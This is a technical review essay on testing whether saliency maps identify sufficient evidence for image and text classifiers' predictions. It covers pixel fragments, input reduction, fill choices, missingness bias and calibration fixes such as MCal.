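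Their main evidence comes from retraining. They trained new ResNet20 networks on the selected 5% of each training image and tested them on the selected 5% of each test image. Average accuracy was 92.49%, compared with 50.25% for random pixels. Fragments selected with one architecture also worked for training another in all six combinations they tried. They conclude that the fragments contain real statistical signals that hold in both training and test images. However, label leakage could also explain the result, because the original network's prediction guided the choice of pixels.

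Existing networks, however, classified one another's fragments poorly. One ResNet18 classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy. On the same fragments, a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, scored 25.8%, while ResNet20 scored 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%.

Carter and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns, each sufficient for classification, and that each network learns its own selection of them. This would explain why ensembles, which average several networks' logits, needed larger fragments than their members did, since each fragment had to work for several networks at once. Another possible explanation, less favourable to the method, is that backward selection finds arrangements of pixels that happen to raise one network's confidence, much as SPOOF does with coloured specks. The scores of 25.8% to 29.2% are well above chance, so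 the fragments contain some evidence other networks can use, but most of their effect depends on the network that selected them.

Whichever explanation is right, the experiment shows only that the 51 pixels were sufficient for the prediction. Hiding them in the full photograph would test whether they were also necessary.

### A question cut to one word

Researchers had already seen similar behaviour in text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the model's prediction stays the same. They defined a word's importance as the fall in confidence when that word is removed, and estimated this fall from the gradient. To find shorter results, they followed several promising sequences of removals at once.

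The best-known example comes from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about paragraphs. In this example's paragraph, Nikola Tesla spends John Jacob Astor's money on his Colorado Springs experiments, and the question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The search cut the question to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

In each of Feng and colleagues' three main tasks, the model received two inputs and the search shortened only one. In SNLI, where the model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither, the search shortened the hypothesis. In VQA, where the model answers questions about pictures, the search shortened the question. Feng and colleagues gave people the original and reduced versions of examples that the models had answered correctly. They later fine-tuned the models to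 be less confident on reduced inputs and repeated the test with newly reduced examples.

| Task | People's score, original | People's score, reduced | People's score, reduced after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| SNLI: follows | 76.40 | 27.66 | 32.37 |
| SNLI: neither | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.50 |
| SNLI: contradicts | 76.20 | 60.60 | 63.90 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 51.85 |

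SQuAD scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and the others are accuracies. People did much worse on most reduced inputs, but hardly worse on the "neither" class. When people chose between a reduced input and one cut at random to the same length, they preferred the reduced one 42% to 62% of the time, depending on the task, so the search's choice of words looked almost random to them.

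However, the model still had the whole paragraph as well as the word "did". It may have favoured "Colorado Springs experiments" as the most likely answer to any question about that paragraph. Running the model with an empty question, as Carton and colleagues used empty texts, would show how much "did" contributed.

Feng and colleagues argue that the models are overconfident on inputs that belong to no class. In one example, the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gave practice grounds for two teams. The search removed "Broncos" first, which made the question unanswerable, but the model's confidence barely changed. Importance scores could also change abruptly. In another question, removing one word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important. A saliency map computed once on the full input can't show these changes.

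Their fine-tuning objective adds a second term to the usual one:

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde{x}}\mathbb{H}\big(f(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs. The second rewards high entropy, meaning probabilities spread evenly over the possible answers, on the reduced inputs $\tilde{x}$. After fine-tuning with both terms, the average reduced input grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs instead did not lengthen the reduced inputs.

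Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. On SQuAD, for example, it rose from 77.41% to 78.03%. Two models can therefore have nearly equal accuracy on whole inputs but behave very differently on fragments, so an isolation test would give them different scores.

Unlike the CIFAR-10 fragments, the reduced texts usually led another model to the same prediction. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a model with a different architecture, and it agreed with the original model 81.3% of the time, where agreement by chance would be about a third. Both models still had the full premise, which must have helped. SNLI's hypotheses are also known to contain wording that reveals the answer without the premise, and two models trained on them could easily learn to rely on the same wording.

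### Masks for the wrong label

The CIFAR-10 experiment lacked a control search for a class that the network had not predicted. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) ran such searches with learned masks in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*. For one CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird, the network was at least 99% confident in "bird" and gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. A mask optimised for "frog" raised the average confidence in "frog" over the insertion curve to 0.71. The mask for "bird" reached 0.90, but the result for "frog" makes that score less impressive.

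Every visible pixel in the image classified as "frog" came unaltered from the bird photograph. This can happen when the fragment keeps only features that count against "bird". Suppose four features contribute +3, +2, −1 and −2 to a score, where a positive total means "bird" and a negative total means "frog". The full input scores +2, but keeping only the last two features gives −3, so the prediction changes to "frog". In an image, the grey pixels can also form a pattern that affects the prediction.

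Gupta and colleagues borrow the terms "complete" and "sound" from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove false ones. An ordinary isolation test checks only completeness, meaning whether the fragment supports the label the network gave. Soundness requires that the same method fail to produce convincing fragments for other labels.

Let $f$ be the network's confidence in a label on the full image, and $g$ the area under the insertion curve, with grey fill, for a map made for that label. Leaving aside small floors that stop tiny probabilities from dominating, the scores are

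$$\text{completeness}=\min\left(\frac{g}{f},1\right)\qquad\text{soundness}=\min\left(\frac{f}{g},1\right)$$

Each image gets its worst score over all the labels. For the frog mask, the floor raises $f$ to 0.001, so soundness is 0.001/0.71, or 0.0014. A rise in confidence on the correct label also lowers soundness, because $g$ then exceeds $f$.

In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a network assigns 0.67 to "desk" and 0.13 to "desktop computer". The third map in the table comes from a method in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020).

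| Method | Area for "desk" | Area for "desktop computer" | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, strong smoothing | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Learned mask, weak smoothing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The weakly smoothed mask would score best on an ordinary insertion test for "desk", but the same method also more than doubles the model's confidence in "desktop computer".

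The pattern held across 1,000 images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Learning a coarse mask and enlarging it gave completeness and soundness scores of 0.84 each, while learning the mask at full resolution gave 0.86 and 0.58. Fong and Vedaldi had introduced such constraints to avoid artefacts. Here the constraints made it much harder to find masks for wrong labels, with little effect on masks for the right one.

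Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A random map scored 0.69, better than the full-resolution mask, because it rarely made the network confident in any label. The method by Phang and colleagues reached 0.84 by returning the same mask for every label, so it never produced a mask specifically to support a wrong one. The score can also penalize a valid mask when a photograph shows two objects. If a dog dominates the full image, softmax may give "cat" a low probability, but a mask that isolates a real cat should raise it.

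Backward selection has no smoothness constraint, and Carter and colleagues ran it only for the predicted class, so we don't know whether 51 pixels of a bird photograph could also make ResNet20 predict "frog". If they could, the 51 pixels that preserve the "bird" prediction would be poor evidence about why the network predicted "bird".

### Masks that exploit one classifier

The risk of finding quirks also arises when a second network learns to produce the masks. In *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) trained a network to hide the parts of each image that one fixed classifier relied on. Most other classifiers also failed on the masked images, which suggested that the masks had removed the objects. But accuracy rose dramatically when the researchers filled the holes by inpainting, which extends the surrounding image into the gap. The masks had left much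 of the evidence in place and had worked partly as adversarial inputs, meaning inputs altered to mislead a classifier.

To fix this, they kept training the classifier on masked images, saved its earlier versions, and trained the masking network against classifiers drawn from that collection. Inpainting no longer helped the classifiers much. Phang and colleagues note a drawback, which is that a mask trained this way shows what any classifier might use and may be inadequate for explaining a specific one. An explanation of one network may need to reveal the quirks that only that network has.

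The inpainting experiment was an occlusion test, so it applies to isolation only indirectly. Phang and colleagues compared masks trained against a fixed classifier with masks trained against a changing pool, judging them mainly by how well they located objects. Masks that hid evidence did very badly with the fixed classifier, while masks that kept evidence did about equally well either way. But locating the object well doesn't rule out quirks, and the frog mask shows that masks that keep evidence can have them too.

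### Newer models

Most of these experiments used older convolutional networks and text models. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) searched for small sufficient fragments in 15 ImageNet models, including large vision transformers. Its tool, ReX, hides combinations of regions, subdivides the combinations that preserve the prediction, and ranks the pixels by how much they seem to matter. It then restores pixels in that order until the original class is again the model's top prediction.

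| Model | Accuracy | Average fragment, share of image |
|---|---|---|
| EVA Giant | 89.4% | 5.4% |
| ViT Large | 90.0% | 9.9% |
| ResNet152-D | 82.8% | 13.4% |
| Inception V3 | 80.0% | 23.9% |

Small fragments therefore occur outside CIFAR-10 and in newer networks too. Kelly and colleagues also reproduced the disagreement between models. Fragments from the best models of the five architectures had an average overlap between 0.14 and 0.30, where 1 means identical. But the researchers did not test whether people could recognise the fragments, so it remains open whether the fragments are meaningless. In earlier work they cite, ReX's fragments nearly always overlapped the object.

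Fragment size is also hard to interpret. Carter and colleagues treat a larger fragment as a sign of less overinterpretation. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small fragments may indicate overfitting, but also that a model with large fragments may just perform poorly on masked images. Inception V3 had one of the largest average fragments and the lowest accuracy of the 15 models, which fits the second suggestion.

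The two studies also reached opposite results for misclassified images. Carter and colleagues found smaller fragments for these than for correctly classified images, while Kelly and colleagues found larger ones, by 2.6% of the image on average. The stopping rules may explain the difference. Carter and colleagues required a fixed confidence and left out images that began below it, whereas ReX stops as soon as the class ranks first, even at very low confidence. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proposes a stricter rule in which the fragment must keep a chosen share of the original confidence. The strictest version requires an exact match, so a fragment that raises the confidence also fails.

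Searches can also end on tiny fragments that contain recognisable parts, as two selected examples show. In a photograph of an otter, *EXP-CAM* (2025) kept about 2% of the pixels, mainly facial features and fur, and the classifier stayed highly confident. When the classifier labelled a wooden toilet seat a paintbrush, the fragment was almost entirely the seat's decorative print.

Large language models also tolerate heavy cuts to their prompts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) deleted an average of 65.3% of the characters from a prompt containing worked examples while preserving the content of the output. Models with about 70 billion parameters tolerated the most deletion. *Prompt Minimization* (Juston, Karim and colleagues, 2026) rewrote prompts instead of deleting parts, and the smaller of the two models it compared worked with the shorter prompts. Neither result is much evidence of overinterpretation,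 because a prompt can contain a lot of redundant text that a person could also do without.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ran a more informative experiment in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removing whole classes of words from the inputs of eight large language models. The task was the same as in SNLI, but the data came from MNLI, whose hypotheses often contain giveaway words such as negations, and ANLI, whose hypotheses were written to fool strong models. The table gives the share of above-chance performance that remained after all nouns were removed.

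| Model | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (older, fine-tuned) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43% | 38% |

Every model that answered directly kept at least 1.5 times as much of its performance on MNLI as on ANLI. Grok 4.7 had the smallest gap, but it was tested on only 400 items per task. To rule out memorised test items, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote 368 new ones, some in MNLI's style and some without its usual giveaways. When they removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others. When they removed the function words that carry the giveaways, this advantage reversed.

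This result supports the view that models exploit real patterns in a dataset. In one respect, it is cleaner evidence than the CIFAR-10 result, because the researchers removed words by a fixed rule, so no search could exploit a model's quirks. They measured accuracy, not confidence, so the result does not show that confidence rises on meaningless fragments.

They also found that damaged inputs pushed models towards a single answer. When the inputs had no nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer on 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%. It kept only 22% of its above-chance performance when judged by its raw answers, but 49% after the researchers subtracted each answer's average score, which removes a constant preference. Without a similar correction, a researcher who reads the confidence in one class during an isolation test can mistake such a shift for evidence in the fragment.

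## What the blank area does to the prediction

Deleting nouns pushed some language models towards a single answer, and blanking out part of an image can do the same to an image classifier. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019), ResNet-50's confidence in "freight car" was 0.832 on a full photograph of a freight car and 0.391 when a grey square covered part of the car. Confidence fell to 0.003 when the car stayed visible but irregular pieces of the background turned grey. A map that highlighted the car would have failed an isolation test with this grey fill. The confidence alone doesn't show whether the network needed the background to recognise the car or the grey pieces misled it.

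Choosing how to fill the blank area means choosing the reference distribution in the formal definition of sufficiency, and each choice assumes something about what missing information looks like.

### Flat colours, noise and blur

Black and the average colour of the training images are the simplest fills. Image networks usually subtract the average colour first, so a region of that colour enters the network as zeros. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that near-zero values are not neutral if only part of the image is blank or the network has biases. A flat colour can also look like real content. In a brain scan, the area around the head is already black, so a black patch may look like an ordinary absence of tissue. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) still uses a single preset masking value to define a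 sufficient explanation of a medical image.

Filling the blank area with noise assumes that a meaningless texture affects all classes equally. The noise breaks up the content it replaces but adds speckle, which may be why the age-estimating network predicted higher ages for noisy faces.

Blurring the blank area assumes that a photograph's coarse layout holds little evidence about its class. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs that a classifier had recognised, and its average confidence in the correct class was still 0.32. When a fragment is shown on a blurred canvas, part of the classifier's confidence therefore comes from the canvas.

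They also removed the bird from each of 1,000 photographs, filled the bird-shaped gap in four ways and ran Inception v3 on the results:

| Fill | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated content | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blur clearly leaves evidence behind, but low accuracy does not show that a fill is neutral. Noise gave the lowest accuracy even though the bird's outline was still visible, perhaps because it disrupted the network's response to the rest of the photograph. Nobody knows what accuracy a neutral fill should give, since the habitat alone may sometimes identify the species.

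### Content from a generator

A generative model can fill the gap with content that fits whatever remains. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* gives the ideal version of this. If $x_S$ is the kept part, $\hat{x}$ a possible remainder of the image and $f_c$ the classifier's confidence in class $c$, the fragment's score is

$$p(c\mid x_S)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}\sim p(\hat{x}\mid x_S)}\big[f_c(x_S,\hat{x})\big]$$

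The average is over all the surroundings the fragment could plausibly have in a real photograph. Nobody can compute the distribution of those surroundings exactly, so the generator approximates it.

The researchers searched for the smallest region that kept ResNet's prediction, filling the rest of the image in six ways. They judged the resulting maps by Dabkowski and Gal's crop score, which needs no fill and so gives none of the six an advantage. They also recorded how often a box around the highlighted pixels failed to match the object.

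| Fill | Crop score (lower is better) | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby kept pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder (a generator) | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| Contextual Attention GAN (a stronger generator) | −0.021 | 57.0% |

A fixed box over the middle half of every image scored 0.414, and only the strongest generator beat it. That generator also had the worst localisation error. The researchers had expected its maps to match the bounding boxes poorly, because the maps keep small pieces of the image and sometimes include context, such as the net around a fish.

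Filling the removed area with a generator is harder in an isolation test than in an occlusion test. Agarwal and Nguyen used the same GAN for both on 50 bird photographs. It produced realistic scenery when it replaced the bird, but when it kept the bird and replaced the scenery, it produced backgrounds with feathers and beaks copied from the bird. The GAN had learned to extend surroundings into a hole but not to invent a scene around an object. In an isolation test, such a fill puts evidence for the class back into the area the test was meant to empty.

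Agarwal and Nguyen conclude that generated fills work better when the search removes evidence than when it keeps evidence. Their removal method had a localisation error of 24.0%, against 27.9% for the method in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. With an ordinary blur, their method's error was still only 24.4%, so the generated fill explains little of the lead, which could come from other differences between the two searches. The earlier paper also reports the opposite preference. Searching for a region to remove produced more artefacts, probably because there are more ways to push a network towards any of 999 other classes than towards one. Both findings can be true, since a search that keeps evidence may be less prone to artefacts and still depend on a worse fill.

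A perfect generator can also let a map pass when it highlights something the classifier ignores. In Dabkowski and Gal's example dataset, only polar bears appear with snow. Suppose that a classifier ignores the snow, and that its confidence in "polar bear" is 0.95 when a bear is visible and 0.05 when none is. An isolation test keeps only the snow. A generator that has learned the dataset paints a bear into, say, 80% of its fills, so the average confidence is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.77. A map that highlights snow therefore passes, although the classifier never used the snow. The 0.77 is a correct estimate of the classifier's average confidence on photographs that contain this snow, but it doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the snow. Qiu and colleagues raise a similar doubt when they object that inpainting replaces features with synthetic content instead of removing them.

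Generators also have their own training distributions. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a diffusion model to fill patches, because scattered single-pixel gaps are out-of-distribution for the generator. *Inpainting Insights* (2026), which uses photorealistic fills to build saliency maps, got its best crop scores by widening each gap by three pixels. Without the widening, a thin rim of the removed object may be enough for the generator to paint the object back in. Even a realistic fill therefore depends on details of the mask that are unrelated to the classifier.

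### Averaging over other inputs

Real inputs can supply the fill instead. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, combine two training examples $x_j$ and $x_k$ using a mask $m$:

$$\tilde{x}_{jk}=m\odot x_j+(1-m)\odot x_k$$

Features that the mask selects come mostly from $x_j$, and the others come mostly from $x_k$. Chen and colleagues average the results over many choices of $x_k$. They look for a region of inputs that leads to a given range of outputs, where inputs outside the region do not, so their aim is broader than scoring one fragment. But the same averaging would work in an isolation test:

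$$f_S(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}f\big(m\odot x+(1-m)\odot x_k\big)$$

If the fragment is snow and 1% of the other photographs contain bears, the average confidence in "polar bear" would be about 0.06, which correctly shows that the classifier ignores the snow. Also, no single canvas can dominate the result.

The method assumes that the kept and replaced features are independent, so in a table of loan applicants, it might combine one person's age of 20 with another person's 30 years of employment. In photographs, it would paste a bear's head into a kitchen, creating hard edges and possibly adding a second object that takes probability away from "polar bear". Chen and colleagues tested their method on four real tabular datasets and two synthetic ones, but not on images, so it is unclear how well the averaging would work on photographs.

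Averaging also requires enough sampled backgrounds, and the average can hide large differences between them. A fragment that gives a confidence of 0.5 on every background has the same average as one that gives 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Reporting the spread as well would distinguish the two fragments.

### Black patches and crossword puzzles

To study how a fill affects predictions, Jain and colleagues divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 16 × 16 pixel patches and removed them step by step, either in random order, most salient first or least salient first. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50 and dropped them from the calculation for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

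Blacking out a random half of each photograph shifted ResNet-50's predictions from a roughly even spread over the classes towards a few unrelated ones, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Scattered black squares look like a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the pattern of missing patches.

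ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first. This order came from a saliency map of a standard ResNet-50, which may have underrated some of the background, so a few of those changes could come from a real loss of evidence. But losing a bit of background can't explain why the model predicted "maze" so often. Jain and colleagues also measured how closely each changed prediction was related to the original in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. With a quarter of the image removed, ResNet-50's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the old ones.

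The researchers call this distortion missingness bias. It appeared in ResNet-18, VGG-16, Inception v3 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial inputs. Filling the blank area with the average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour per pixel instead of black made little difference. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it, and the researchers could still roughly recognise fully blurred images by eye. The bias was also weaker with very large patches.

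That last result matters for isolation tests because a Grad-CAM explanation map darkens the image smoothly and leaves one or two bright blobs, which look much less like a crossword than a grid of black squares does. Tests that leave scattered patches or pixels are closer to Jain and colleagues' set-up. On ImageNet, the bias should usually lower an isolated fragment's score, because few photographs show mazes or cartons. If the photograph shows a maze, the bias would raise the score and make a poor map look good.

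The bias can also make a good map indistinguishable from a random one. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, and for ResNet-50 the top-ranked patches agreed between colours hardly more than randomly chosen patches would. They then removed the top-ranked patches according to four LIME maps: ResNet-50's own, one from a second ResNet-50, one from ViT-S and a random one. Removing them changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate for all four maps. On ViT-S, removing patches according to its own map changed the predictions fastest, followed by the map from a second ViT-S, while using the ResNet-50 and random maps had little effect.

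### Removing patches from a transformer

A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid, so it can't process an image with a hole in it. A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also records the patch's position. Its later layers use attention, which lets each token take in information from the others and works with any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of the removed patches before the later layers. The remaining tokens kept their positions, and those layers received nothing in place of the missing ones.

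When tokens were dropped, ViT-S kept a nearly even spread of predictions, and its original prediction often stayed the same with large parts of the image missing. When the prediction changed, the new one tended to be related, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Dropping tokens also avoids inconsistency from the choice of fill colour, because no fill is needed.

This is good evidence that ViT-S copes better with deleted patches than ResNet-50 does with black ones, but it doesn't prove that deleting patches is neutral. ViT-S trained on complete sets of 196 tokens, so a set of ten is unfamiliar, and the positions of those ten reveal the shape of the kept region. A stable prediction could also come from a shortcut in the remaining patches. The method can only delete whole patches, so Jain and colleagues dropped any patch that a mask partly covered.

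Dropping patches explains only part of ViT-S's advantage over ResNet-50. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the patches instead, ViT-S still showed significantly less bias than ResNet-50, though more than when the patches were dropped. A black patch that reaches the attention layers still influences the tokens around it.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example of blank areas changing a prediction. The researchers trained a ViT-B/16 vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans. It correctly predicted "tumour" on a full scan and on one set of relevant patches. When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". The architecture could have ignored the blacked-out patches, but the researchers passed them in as black squares.

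### Measuring the shift

Jain and colleagues tracked the bias through the entropy of the predicted classes, which falls as predictions pile up on a few of them. Sridhar and colleagues compare the class frequencies directly. Let $p_c$ be the share of full inputs for which the model predicts class $c$, and $q_c$ the share after random features have gone missing. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

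$$\text{missingness bias}=\sum_c q_c\,\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Suppose a model labels half of the full scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 90% of the masked scans "healthy". The bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If masking left the label frequencies unchanged, the bias would be 0.

The bias can be 0 even when masking changes every prediction. If masking swapped all the "tumour" and "healthy" predictions, for example, the frequencies would still be half and half. A positive bias isn't always a fault, because "healthy" is a sensible prediction once a mask has covered the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this by showing that the shift persists when they avoid masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely.

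The formula also leaves out the model's confidence, which an isolation test measures. If confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.55 but the predicted class stays the same, the bias does not change. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) find that models systematically give unreliable probabilities on inputs altered for explanations.

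### A linear correction

Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheap repair called MCal. They leave the model frozen and adjust its logits. If $z'$ is the list of logits for a masked input, the corrected logits are $Wz'+b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ adds a constant to each class. With $\hat{y}$ as the model's prediction on the full input, they choose $W$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln\,\text{softmax}(Wz'+b)_{\hat{y}}\big]$$

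This loss is lower when the corrected model gives a masked input the same label that the original model gave the full input. The loss is convex in the logits, and the corrected logits depend linearly on $W$ and $b$, so the loss is convex in $W$ and $b$ too. Any local minimum is therefore global and gives the best linear correction for this objective on the data used, though a linear correction may not be enough. The solution isn't unique, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

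For the four classes of brain scan, MCal has 20 parameters, and fitting it took at most five seconds in the researchers' timing runs. It would have 1,001,000 parameters for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting in such cases and suggest a penalty on large corrections or a simpler $W$ that rescales each logit separately. They also recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of missing features, since the bias grows with that share.

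The tests of MCal covered eight medical datasets. ViT-B/16 classified brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered two sets of medical exam questions, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, handled three tables of patient data. On one of the imaging datasets, the bias was 0.170 for the unmodified model, 0.097 with the missing patches filled in the average colour, and 0.0088 with MCal. Attention masks, which stop the transformer from using the missing patches, reduced it only to 0.150.

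That last number is hard to reconcile with Jain and colleagues' results. One possible reason is that the networks and tasks differ, since medical scans vary much less than ImageNet photographs. Another is that some of the remaining 0.150 reflects missing evidence, because the test removed up to 15 of every 16 patches. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two of the three tables, so such support does not guarantee neutral behaviour.

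MCal often beat retraining the whole model on masked inputs when it used a separate correction for each fraction of missing features, which is the version behind its reported scores. With a single correction for all fractions, it usually did worse than retraining.

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs. Their evidence on class frequencies is strong, but adjusting the constants in $b$ can restore them without correcting many individual predictions. Accuracy is a better guide, but they describe it as "comparable" in one place and improved at every share of missing features in another. If the gain in accuracy is small, MCal may mostly be spreading the errors more evenly over the classes.

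### What happens to sufficiency scores

On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP, which both score features by removing them, had better sufficiency scores with the corrected model than with the original. Sridhar and colleagues take this to mean that the explanations improved. But MCal trains the model to repeat its original prediction on masked inputs, and the sufficiency score is better when the model does that, so even a bad map's score may improve.

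Suppose a model is 0.90 confident in "tumour" on a full scan. One saliency map keeps only the tumour, and another keeps only healthy tissue. When black patches cover the rest of the scan, the "tumour" logit is 1 below the "healthy" logit for the first map and 2 below it for the second. A correction then adds 2 to the "tumour" logit for masked inputs.

| Kept part | Confidence before | Confidence after | Sufficiency score before | Sufficiency score after |
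|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Healthy tissue | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Both scores improve a lot, although neither map has changed. The gap between the scores, which is the useful comparison, grows from 0.15 to 0.23. Scoring a random ranking on both models would show how much more LIME and SHAP improve than a random ranking does.

Correction can also change the maps, because LIME and SHAP build them from the model's outputs on masked inputs. After correction, LIME's maps of the brain scans tended to give less weight to patches at the border. For one exam question answered by GPT-4o-mini, the word "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained importance, which makes medical sense. These are selected examples of maps that look more plausible, and Sridhar and colleagues say the exam-question result still needs expert validation and tests of faithfulness.

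### Whether the corrected model is the same model

An explanation should describe the model that made the prediction, and retraining fails this requirement most clearly. Jain and colleagues call a retrained network a surrogate and warn that conclusions about it may not hold for the original.

MCal stays much closer to the original model because it leaves everything up to the logits unchanged. A correction made only of constants is easy to defend as an adjustment to the measurement, like subtracting the weight of a container, but a full matrix is harder to defend because it can use the logit for one class as evidence for another. Suppose a fragment of a tumour slightly raises the logit for a rare tumour type but leaves "healthy" well ahead. The matrix could learn to turn that small rise into a confident "tumour" prediction. The fragment would then pass the isolation test even though the rise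 had almost no effect on the original model's decision.

Applying MCal to full inputs could also change the prediction being studied. Researchers could avoid this by using a separate correction for each share of missing features and correcting only the masked inputs. They could then report scores with and without the correction. If a map beats random rankings in both cases, the conclusion depends little on the correction, but if it does so only with the correction, MCal may be responsible for the result.

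The objection is limited because people want to explain the prediction on the full scan, and the original model's reaction to black squares isn't a clean measure of that either. MCal also learns from random masks, so it has no built-in bias toward the fragments that any one saliency method selects.

### Weighting by familiarity

Another repair leaves the classifier's logits alone and multiplies its confidence by Qiu and colleagues' familiarity score. To compute the score, a separate ResNet-50 finds $h$, the highest cosine similarity between an image's internal features and the weights of any class. The score is

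$$s=\frac{h_{\text{masked}}-h_{\text{grey}}}{h_{\text{original}}-h_{\text{grey}}}$$

with values outside the range from 0 to 1 clipped. Qiu and colleagues justify the multiplication with a rule of probability:

$$p(c,\text{familiar}\mid x)=p(\text{familiar}\mid x)\;p(c\mid\text{familiar},x)$$

They use the classifier's confidence for the last term. But that confidence is what is in doubt when the image is unfamiliar, and multiplying it by a small weight doesn't make it more accurate.

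The weighting was designed for building saliency maps and for deletion tests. In an isolation test, it would penalize small fragments, because they leave most of the image grey. A tiny fragment with a confidence of 0.95 and a familiarity of 0.2 would score 0.19, while a large, vague region with a confidence of 0.50 and a familiarity of 0.8 would score 0.40.

On ImageNet, RISE maps built with the familiarity weighting scored slightly better than normal RISE maps on an ordinary deletion test. On PASCAL VOC with ResNet-50, they scored worse, at 0.212 against 0.187 (lower is better). They scored better there, at 0.083 against 0.120, only when Qiu and colleagues also weighted the deletion test by familiarity. That test uses the same familiarity score used to build the maps, so it is not an independent check. For ImageNet, training the network that produces the score took 144 hours on four graphics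 processors.

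## The objection that fragments are out of distribution

Weighting confidence by familiarity assumes that a model's answers on unfamiliar inputs deserve less trust. Some researchers go further and object to any test that relies on such answers. Their objection would rule out most isolation tests.

### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar input

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known version of the objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When removing part of an image lowers a network's accuracy, the removed part may have been informative, or the altered image may be unlike anything the network trained on. To test the effect of unfamiliarity, they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact images classified 0.5% of the altered images correctly, compared with 76.68% of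 intact ones. Networks trained from scratch on altered images scored 63.53%. The remaining pixels were therefore informative enough to classify most of the photographs, but the network trained on intact images couldn't use them.

The same doubt applies to a rise in confidence.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, don't think this argument is strong enough. For a single trained model, they write, "there is no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence". The prediction changed because the researcher replaced some features. Asking how the model would have answered if it had been trained on such inputs means asking about a different model.

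A toy dataset from Hooker and colleagues supports this reply, although they used it to argue the opposite. Its 16 features share a strong source of noise, and only four also carry information about the label. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, the accuracy of a fixed linear model fell quickly, which they took as a failure of the test.

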